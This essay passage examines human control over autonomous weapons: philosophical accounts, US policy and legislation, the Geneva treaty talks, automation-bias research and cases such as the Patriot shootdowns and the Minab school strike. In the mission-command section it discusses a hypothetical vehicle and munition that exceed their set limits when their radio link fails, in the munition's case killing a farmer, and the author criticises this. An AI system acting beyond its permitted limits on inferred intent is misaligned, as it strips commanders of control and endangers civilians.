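Tracing fails earlier, during training and planning. It fails even on the short search if the designer never told anyone about tractors and did not feel responsible for how the army used her product. On the long search, a commander meets the tracing condition if he has read the test report, knows that people farm the area and accepts that he will have to answer for the result. If the munition then kills the farmer, the commander is to blame because he knowingly launched a weapon that could not respond to the farmer's presence.

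Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules are the strictest. The short search leaves the operator with only a veto, which they accept only for defence against attack. They would require the operator at least to approve the target. This is probably also safer for the farmer than a veto, because if the operator is distracted for three seconds, the attack goes ahead unless it needs approval.

Ekelhof's account describes the planning of both searches well but does not establish whether that planning was enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini rightly object that control through planning suits targets whose location is known in advance, but not those the weapon comes across. Analysts can identify a bunker the day before a strike because it will still be a bunker when the weapon arrives, but the planners of the long search never identified any particular vehicle. Each of them may have contributed some control without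 anyone having had the chance to spare the farmer.

### Control before launch

A commander who cannot intervene during an attack could try to think it through beforehand. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that the commander should sign an "advance control directive". Kate Devitt, an Australian philosopher and cognitive scientist, takes the idea from medicine, where patients since the 1970s have used advance care directives to say which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves. Her version is meant for machines that act too fast, too slowly or in numbers too large for a person to follow.

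Before signing the directive, the commander would work with lawyers, engineers and other experts and rehearse the mission in simulation. The simulation would slow down a swarm's split-second reactions and speed up an underwater drone's long patrol. The directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also state which functions the manufacturer is responsible for and which the commander is responsible for. As with medical consent, the signature would mean little if the commander had been misled. In the tractor case, the directive might allow attacks only on two named roads and only before dawn.

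This would help a lot with tracing, because somebody would have studied the weapon and accepted responsibility for it in writing. It would help less with tracking. Devitt herself reports a lot of evidence that care directives have not led to the outcomes that matter, since a patient's condition can change quickly in ways that nobody planned for. She replies that engineers can limit what a machine does and that, unlike a patient, it won't change its mind. But they can't limit what the farmers or the enemy do. The comparison is also weakened because a care directive guides a doctor or relative at the bedside, who may notice that the patient never had this situation in mind, and nobody is in that position with the munition. Patients also accept risks to their own bodies, whereas the people the munition might kill have not agreed to the risk.

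Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use the same title, *Meaningful Human Command*, for a different proposal. They argue that armies should stop aiming for control, because it depends on radio links that an enemy will jam and slows machines to human speed. They would extend mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army, to machines. The commander states a mission's purpose and limits, and subordinates work out how to achieve that purpose within those limits. A machine could even delegate parts of its task to other machines.

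Their example is a driverless vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but it is in a radio dead zone and the message does not arrive. It takes the detour anyway, because the commander's priority was to save the soldier. The commander learns of the detour while it is under way and approves.

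Hepworth and colleagues consider this a success, and in their story it is. But the limit stopped holding as soon as the link failed, which is when a limit on a weapon matters most. Suppose a munition must get approval before attacking anything outside its search area. The link fails, and the munition mistakes a farmer's vehicle just beyond the boundary for an armoured one. It infers that the commander would want the vehicle destroyed, attacks it, and kills the farmer. A weapon that cannot reach its commander should break off, even if it misses some real targets.

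Mission command among people also depends on the subordinate's own responsibility. A lieutenant who exceeds her orders will have to justify it, and her commander trusts her partly because she knows this. The prospect of an inquiry does not deter a machine. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust does not extend to machines, and they leave accountability with the commander. The commander then takes the blame even though the machine chooses the means, which is fair only if he can predict reasonably well what it will do. They concede that prediction may not always be possible. They also argue that responsibility never disappears, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the launch, but taking part in that chain does not by itself make anyone blameworthy.

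### What people can settle in advance

Some critics of autonomous weapons, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, insist that a human must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject this as a general rule, since a person can control something from a distance and through machines. But they also doubt that following official procedures is enough, because a general can have a duty to weigh the relevant factors without being able to do it. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon. These factors include its accuracy, the civilians nearby, whether it can comply with the law in that place, how much supervision the mission needs, whether the staff could shut it down at once, whether the enemy could hack it and how well its operators are trained.

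A decision made in advance can replace judgement at the moment of attack if the facts behind it will stay the same until the strike, or if the weapon can reliably detect that they have changed and stop. An incoming missile will still be a missile when it is intercepted, but a soldier can surrender in a second and a family can walk up to a parked tank, so no earlier decision can settle whether it is lawful to fire at the soldier or the tank. The short search passes this test because ten minutes leave little time for change and someone is watching for it, while the long search fails however conscientiously the commander prepared. A directive could improve the long search by restricting the roads, the hours and the kinds of target, but tighter restrictions would make it more like a series of short searches.

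An essay from the Hoover Institution suggests that control may be nearly impossible at the time of use, and that people have the most control earlier, when they make the political decisions and do the early research. This is good advice for investigators, who also examine training and design after a plane crash. But it is an incomplete account of control over an attack, because a designer can influence how often a munition mistakes a tractor for a tank, but not whether a farmer is in the field at the time of the attack.

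### Objections to the standard

Critics say that the term is too vague to apply. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that it still has no universally accepted definition and is therefore hard to use in legislation. Roff and Moyes had already replied in 2016 that "meaningful" only signals that negotiators still have to decide what kind of control is necessary, and that this decision is political. That was a fair answer then, but it becomes less satisfying with each year that they don't decide. CCW negotiators have meanwhile moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (Hepworth et al.), which is hardly more precise.

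A better reply is that the law of war already relies on words such as "excessive" and "feasible", which people learn to apply through cases. The accounts of control also have more in common than their vocabulary suggests. The long search is deficient under all of them, except Ekelhof's on a purely procedural reading. They differ on the short search, but if-then rules like those Amoroso and Tamburrini propose could settle that difference for particular weapons. Some vagueness would remain. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people who agree on the tracking condition can still disagree about which reasons are relevant and how reliably a system must respond to them.

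Another objection is that older weapons never met the standard. The Hoover essay points out that nobody controls a bullet after firing it. Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*, add that many countries already use defensive systems with automatic modes, because several missiles arriving at once could overwhelm a human crew. If all these weapons fail the standard, it would rule out a great deal of warfare that almost everybody accepts.

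But the standard applies to the attack, not to the projectile. A bullet usually arrives within a second or two, while what the shooter saw is still true. An artillery shell may take a minute, but it lands near a place that somebody chose. Both leave less time for the facts to change than even the short search does. Defensive guns need an exception, which Amoroso and Tamburrini provide. Some older weapons fail the standard, most clearly anti-personnel mines, which can stay active for years and explode under whoever steps on them. Most countries have banned these mines, so the standard fits past judgements about weapons fairly well.

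The hardest objection is that control can increase while accuracy falls. Suppose an army removes the munition's classifier and has an operator steer it by blurred video over a jammed link. A human now selects every target, but more farmers die. On Roff and Moyes's list, intervention has improved and reliability has worsened, but they give no way to weigh one against the other. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that meaningful control has decreased if the new arrangement responds less well to the reasons for sparing farmers, even though a person is steering.

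Amoroso and Tamburrini cannot say this so easily, because a human decision about life and death matters to them apart from its results. Yet they accept a mere veto for missile defence, where a human might be too slow to save the people under attack. Since they let results count there, they need to explain how many additional deaths they would accept elsewhere to keep the decision human. Part of the answer comes from the duty to take precautions, which requires attackers to choose the feasible means that best spare civilians. An army with good evidence that the self-guiding munition kills fewer bystanders than the operator does should therefore prefer it, but only in conditions like those in which it gathered the evidence. It could arrange such conditions for a ten-minute flight over watched ground, but not for a day-long flight over a whole farming district.

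## Human judgment in US policy and in the treaty talks

American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The phrase has been in Directive 3000.09 since 2012, and US diplomats have also preferred it to "control" in the CCW talks. A US commander who wanted to send the munition over a farming district for a day would therefore not have to show that anybody had meaningful human control over it.

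### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise this judgment. The people who authorise or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. The Congressional Research Service explains that the judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. A person exercises judgment by studying an area, deciding that a loitering munition is suitable and launching it, even if the munition then finds and attacks its target alone.

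The directive does not define "appropriate". In 2018 the US delegation told the CCW that the right level of human judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of the same weapon. Missile defence makes some flexibility unavoidable, but a flexible standard also leaves the department to judge its own compliance, and outsiders can rarely prove that it has failed to comply.

The procedure is more definite. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs another approval before it enters service, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official. Four groups of weapons are exempt:

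- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect a base, or a ship or vehicle with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only objects;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed craft, again by targeting only objects;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for instance by jamming electronics.

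The exemptions therefore cover the defensive guns that navies already use, but not a munition that searches for vehicles. A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed craft is exempt only if it will not select new targets when its radio link fails. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need.

The reviewing officials check that the design allows human judgment, that the weapon will keep to the time and area its users intend, and that the test plan is adequate. They look at the test results before the weapon enters service. Engineers must retest the software if they change it or if machine learning has changed how the weapon operates. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily, see what the weapon is doing, and switch its functions on and off. The military services must provide training and doctrine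 that teach commanders and operators the weapon's limits under realistic conditions, and must review both periodically.

These rules are demanding, but like a weapons review, they cover a type of weapon, not each use. The officials might approve the munition from the tractor case after seeing it perform only short searches. Unless they attached conditions, a commander could later send it on a day-long search. The main safeguard would then be that commander's training and judgment.

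### "Always in the loop"

A Defense Department official gave a much stricter account of the policy in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The official said that the armed forces ensure "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that, under the directive, an operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

The Congressional Research Service contradicts this, explaining that a weapon can meet the requirement for human judgment without a human in the loop. The directive's structure supports this reading. It includes an approval procedure for lethal weapons that select and engage targets without an operator, which would have no purpose if the directive prohibited such weapons.

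The official may have meant that a person always decides to launch. That is true, but a soldier also decides to lay a mine, so such a promise rules out no weapon. The official also said that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. Together, the two statements could turn operators into moral crumple zones, because the public would blame whoever launched an unlinked munition for hitting a target they did not choose.

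### The January memo and the order to revise

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo calling for an "AI-first" fighting force. He ordered officials to write "any lawful use" terms into the department's AI contracts and set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that the memo "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment.

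That is probably too strong. A strategy memo does not repeal a directive by omitting its central phrase. The Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as being in force in April, and the department's official relied on the directive when speaking to NOTUS. Since 2023 the law has also required the secretary to notify Congress of any change to the directive within 30 days and to explain it. Human Rights Watch is more convincing about the direction of policy. An officer who has to choose between meeting a deadline and running a longer trial now knows that the secretary prefers meeting the deadline. And because the directive is not a statute, the new board might be able to waive parts of it.

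In June, President Trump told the military and the national security agencies to speed up their adoption of AI, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, and he gave the department until early September to revise the directive. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to ask what was guiding the revision. He told NOTUS that taking people out of targeting decisions makes it easier to kill and so easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who had worked on the previous revision, was less worried about a new text because he trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons, but he wanted Congress to write the human role into law.

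The department does not appear to have published a revision by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 directive still seems to apply.

### The Senate's version

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement. Commanders and operators would also have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona had sought a provision to keep lethal force under human authority. The committee's draft includes much of a bill that Kelly wrote with a member of the House.

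The draft is more specific than the directive. It would require that operators be able to supervise a system, receive enough data to monitor it, and intervene or end its operation. Each system would need a fail-safe that permits manual control, and it would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill would also write the existing review process into law, set up a repository of failures and near misses, and ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

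The directive allows munitions that have no data link, but the bill's conditions on supervision and intervention, read literally, would prohibit them. The department's lawyers would probably reply that an automatic cut-off is a way of ending an operation and that supervision can take place before launch. The bill does not settle this, and NOTUS notes that the bill never details what human judgment would look like. The rule on records is clearer and would give investigators evidence they now often lack. The rule on testing depends on an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

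The bill also covers software that helps plan attacks, which the directive largely does not address. That software has caused much of the recent controversy. Early in the war with Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. A rule about autonomous weapons would not have affected that strike.

None of this is law yet. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it, and on 26 October *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) still described Congress as considering safeguards. For now, Congress mostly receives information. The department must notify Congress of changes to the directive and, until the end of 2029, report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

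### Anthropic's two exceptions

In July 2025 the department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to the AI companies Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later asked them to allow the use of their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its terms but refused to allow the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, bar contractors from working with it and phase out its products within six months. According to Human Rights Watch, Hegseth soon signed a deal with OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use" of its technology.

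Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a practical reason for refusing. He accepted that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but said today's most advanced models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. A company usually knows more than its customers about how its product fails. Because Amodei objected to the models' current reliability, his objection could no longer apply as they improve.

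The department worried that Anthropic might disapprove of certain operations and try to restrict them. Its concern grew after the company asked how the armed forces were using Claude, which had reportedly played a part in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The department has a serious constitutional argument. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off funding, but neither chooses a software company's management. A commander also cannot plan an operation around a tool whose maker may withdraw permission halfway through.

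These arguments support a company's right to warn a buyer or decline a sale, and a government's right to buy elsewhere. They don't establish what the limits on weapon autonomy should be. Allowing "all lawful purposes" sets few limits specific to autonomous weapons, because American law contains few. The department can rewrite its own directive, and the Congressional Research Service points out that Congress has not legislated on the department's use of AI models or on their reliability. Anthropic's contract terms would have set some limits, but privately and for only one supplier. Congress could set limits for all suppliers by turning the directive into a statute or by refusing to fund particular uses.

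Anthropic sued in a federal court in California on 9 March and petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington. The California judge blocked the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend them, which, according to the Congressional Research Service, undid the California order. Both rulings covered only what would happen while the case continued, and neither decided whether the government may treat a company as a security risk because of the terms it insists on.

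### The talks in Geneva

The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and in 2023 they asked a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", a mandate quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The elements might become part of a treaty or a political declaration, or they might not be used at all. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired 30 days of formal meetings over three years and kept revising a draft that delegates called the rolling text.

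According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, In den Bosch asked the experts whether people must always have direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages its target, or whether they can sometimes exercise control indirectly, before the weapon makes its selection. The draft in CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The term "context-appropriate" allowed both answers, much as "appropriate" does in the American directive.

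In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 states, including France and Germany, that the draft was good enough to negotiate from. Article 36 noted in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* that Britain was not among them. By August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted more than 70 states that held this view, 66 of them members of the CCW.

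### What the experts agreed

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It contains the first description of a lethal autonomous weapon that all CCW members have accepted. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the legal scholar Aurel Sari on EJIL: Talk!, quotes the description. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target in a way that results in loss of life and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

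In den Bosch stated for the record how delegates understood these words, according to a United Nations transcript of that day's meeting. Whether they apply to a system depends on what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. As under the Pentagon's definitions, people have selected the target if they pick out a particular formation, but not if they name only a class of targets. Washington and its critics therefore now largely agree on which weapons are in dispute.

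Sari thinks the description may be too broad. In a network of sensors and analytical software, almost any component might be capable of contributing to an attack. A state might then have to carry out a weapons review of equipment that is not a weapon. Modern armies' drones and software increasingly work as such a network, so the problem is likely to come up in any negotiation.

The agreement on control is harder to interpret. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting for the next conference, at which In den Bosch summarised the agreement. The experts required control and human judgment to ensure that attacks comply with the law of armed conflict, and specified how people should exercise them. They also required that people be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances.

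The order of the words may matter. In a statement to the final session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the experts to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Hours before the adoption, Turkey's delegate referred to the wording as "control and human judgment". Only the judgment is plainly human in that phrase, so a government could argue that limits programmed into the weapon count as control. The South Korean magazine 한겨레21 reported in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that the experts had dropped phrases on human control and protection. Austria complained that a few delegations had insisted at the last minute on deletions and on changes, some of them fundamental.

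Turkey also stated that the wording creates no legal standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant direct human control. Russia declared that human control is important but that each state should choose what form that control takes. If other governments read the text this way, a commander could satisfy it by planning carefully before launch, as under the American directive.

The experts also agreed on measures concerning responsibility and accountability. In March Stop Killer Robots (2026) welcomed a passage in the draft recognising that states cannot transfer responsibility or accountability to machines. CCW members had already accepted a similar principle in 2019. The principle prevents a government from blaming its software, but it doesn't identify the person who must answer for a strike or close the gap in criminal law for reckless commanders.

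### No mandate for a treaty

The report went to the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva, planned for 16–20 November 2026. Human Rights Watch had concluded in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Austria warned that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the remaining disputes.

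The conference ran over into Saturday 21 November and ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing IHL covers these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a mandate, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. In September, China had asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept, and Britain for one with broad support.

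Delegates instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. They will decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only when the drafting is finished. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

Both descriptions are fair. The experts may now draft an instrument, which they could not do before. But the states that oppose binding rules can still veto the result, and they have two more years to field weapons that they will later be reluctant to give up. Governments that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way would probably start without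 them too, though it might still influence their allies and the companies that sell to them.

### The same munition under three sets of rules

The ICRC wants the eventual instrument to set stricter limits than the experts agreed on. In a working paper presented to their last session, the ICRC (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It would allow armies to use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and not against ordinary trucks or buildings that soldiers are using. Since 2021 the ICRC has also asked that such weapons be used only where no civilians are present, with limits on the duration, area and scale of their operation, and under the supervision of someone who can intervene in time.

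The table applies these proposals, the directive, and the experts' text to the munition from the tractor case and to drones ordered to kill everyone they find.

| | Directive 3000.09 | 2026 expert text | ICRC proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute search for armoured vehicles, with a radio link | Allowed after senior review | Probably allowed | Allowed if the area is empty of civilians |
| Day-long search of farmland, without a link | Allowed after senior review, if the commander judges it appropriate | Depends on whether the user can understand the likely effects | Prohibited |
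| Drones sent to kill everyone in an area | No specific ban, but senior review and IHL apply | No specific ban, but IHL applies | Prohibited |
| Who must comply | US forces | Nobody yet | Nobody yet |

The directive and the expert text differ less over the munition than the diplomatic dispute suggests. Both accept that a person's judgment before launch may be enough, and neither sets a maximum duration, area or error rate. The directive has the advantage of a working procedure, so if an American munition killed the farmer, investigators could ask for two sets of approvals, the test results, and the operators' training records. The expert text could eventually give other governments a common standard for questioning the strike, but it does not yet give them a procedure for doing so.

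The ICRC's limits would change accountability the most. Under either of the other standards, a commander who ordered the day-long search could say it had seemed appropriate, and an investigator would have to reconstruct what he knew about the tractors, the light and the classifier. If a treaty prohibited unsupervised searches of places where civilians live and work, the investigator would need to show only that the commander knew people farmed the area and launched the munition anyway. The rule would also forbid some searches that would have harmed nobody, which armies that expect to fight under heavy jamming consider a serious drawback.

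## What human supervisors can do in practice

The ICRC's proposals and the Senate's bill both rely on a human supervisor being able to tell when the machine is wrong. Whether she can depends on how much time she has, what she can see beyond the software's own data, and whether her superiors would accept a refusal. Without these conditions, she approves the strike but exercises little judgment, and she may become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent.

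### Trusting a machine too much or too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Psychologists call it an error of commission when a person follows the machine's bad advice, and an error of omission when a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert.

In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues studied both errors in students who flew a simulated aircraft, some of them with a computer that monitored the gauges. The computer was usually right but failed to announce a few events. Students without it noticed 97% of those events, and students who had it noticed only 59%. When the gauges contradicted the computer's recommendation, students followed the computer about 65% of the time, although the researchers had told them the gauges were completely reliable.

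*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when evidence shows that the advice is better than one's own judgment. An operator who dismisses a correct warning that a building is a clinic can do as much harm as one who believes a false report that it is a barracks.

Supervisors can also lose *situational awareness*, the grasp of what is happening around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People who only watch a task understand its current state less well than people who perform it, so when the machine fails they first have to work out what is going on. Their attention also fades. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. The watchers missed more jumps after the first half hour. A sailor watching an automatic gun has a similar task, but may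 wait months for the event he is watching for.

Time pressure makes all this worse, because checking takes much longer than agreeing. Better software does not necessarily reduce the bias. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people make more of these errors with automation that is consistently accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. An army that improves its software will probably make fewer mistakes overall, but its reviewers may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

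### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The instructions described the source of the recommendation as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

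People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. This is plausible, but about half of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, and the rates only indirectly indicate who deferred to the AI wrongly.

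Evidence from soldiers is scarce. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of all trials in the easier rounds with AI advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. For only the trials in which the advice was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

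Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion is much more common than automation bias. That conclusion is doubtful, because the cadets' figure seems to include those who answered correctly, saw the AI agree and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues say they kept only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, which should be roughly half of them. But 236 cadets, with five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would produce about 524 trials in total, and the cadets' percentages are based on 516.

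The difference between cadets and the public is better supported, though its cause is unclear. In the practice rounds, the public identified only 52% of the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, against 77% for the cadets, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the public also took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove that West Point's training caused the gap. Encouragingly, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, whether the adviser was a human or a machine.

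Neither experiment reproduces the work of checking a target list. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which probably protected them from relying on it too much, whereas an officer reviewing a list usually sees the machine's answer first. The experiments also did not test errors of omission.

### Twenty targets among a thousand objects

Even a conscientious reviewer has a hard job if lawful targets are rare, because a larger share of the software's flags will be wrong. Suppose software examines 1,000 objects, of which 20 are lawful targets, and correctly classifies 95% of the targets and 95% of the other objects. It flags 19 of the 20 targets and 49 of the other 980 objects. So 49 of its 68 flags, or 72%, are wrong, even though the software is 95% accurate. If 500 of the objects had been lawful targets, only 5% of the flags would have been wrong.

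A reviewer now checks the 68 flags. If she never rejects a real target and catches 60% of the false flags, she stops 29 false flags and approves about 20, along with the 19 real targets. About half of the strikes she approves will hit something that is not a lawful target.

She would catch more false flags if she had more time. Suppose she catches 60% of them when she spends one minute on each flag, and each further minute lets her catch 60% of those still left. If she spends *t* minutes on each flag, she will pass 49 × 0.4<sup>*t*</sup> false ones on average.

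| Time per flag | False flags approved | Lawful targets approved | Share of approvals that are wrong | Time for all 68 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 36.1 | 19 | 66% | 23 minutes |
| 1 minute | 19.6 | 19 | 51% | 1 hour 8 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 7.8 | 19 | 29% | 2 hours 16 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 1.3 | 19 | 6% | 4 hours 32 minutes |

The catch rates are invented, and a real reviewer would tire. Still, careful review takes a modest amount of labor. Spending four minutes on each of 1,000 flags takes 67 hours, which nine people could do in one shift. A headquarters that allows only 20 seconds per flag has usually chosen to employ too few reviewers or to strike too quickly.

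More time helps only if the reviewer can check flags against an independent source. Suppose 10 of the 49 false flags come from an outdated database entry and she consults the same database. She will approve those 10 however long she looks, so with four minutes per flag she would wrongly approve about 11 instead of one.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries, which shoot down missiles and aircraft, destroyed two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and ten days later a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

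The main facts are well established because both governments investigated. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic friend-or-foe query. According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but waiting could have killed them if it had been a missile.

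Horowitz and Kahn describe each accident as a cascade of human and machine failures. An error in an automated aid started each cascade, and the organisation's habit of relying on automatic settings made it worse. Lawful targets were also very rare. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported that Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks during a month in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a tiny error rate could produce more false alarms than correct warnings.

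In the shootdowns, trained soldiers acted on a machine's wrong classification, with fatal results. Nobody published a count of the false alarms that crews caught, so the shootdowns cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Target lists in Gaza

Israel's army has used two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues write that the army used them to generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. The controversy is mostly about how carefully people checked the results.

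In April 2024 the magazine +972 published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. They said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and the army knew it was wrong about roughly 10% of them. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to make sure the target was a man. If these figures are right, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people, and checking the target's sex would have spared few of them.

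The army denied this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, relying on an investigation by *The Washington Post*, think the claim about seconds was probably incorrect. They think the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept.

Without records of individual reviews, outsiders cannot determine how long officers took or how many people died because of the software's errors. But people are responsible under either account. If the six officers are right, their superiors allowed them to approve killings after a glance. If the *Post* is right, commanders knowingly accepted a certain rate of mistakes, which may be worse because a commander who sets an error rate can't use haste as an excuse.

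### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. Boys studied on the ground floor, and an Iranian prosecutor counted more boys than girls among the dead, although news reports usually call it a girls' school.

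The evidence that American missiles hit the school is strong. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to two US cruise missiles and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. The site once belonged to a naval base, but the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that satellite images show a wall between the two since 2015. A preliminary US inquiry reportedly blamed old targeting data, which Just Security traces to the Defense Intelligence Agency's coding of the site. Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that using such data shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

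The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say that the investigator submitted a first version in April and that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has held on to it.

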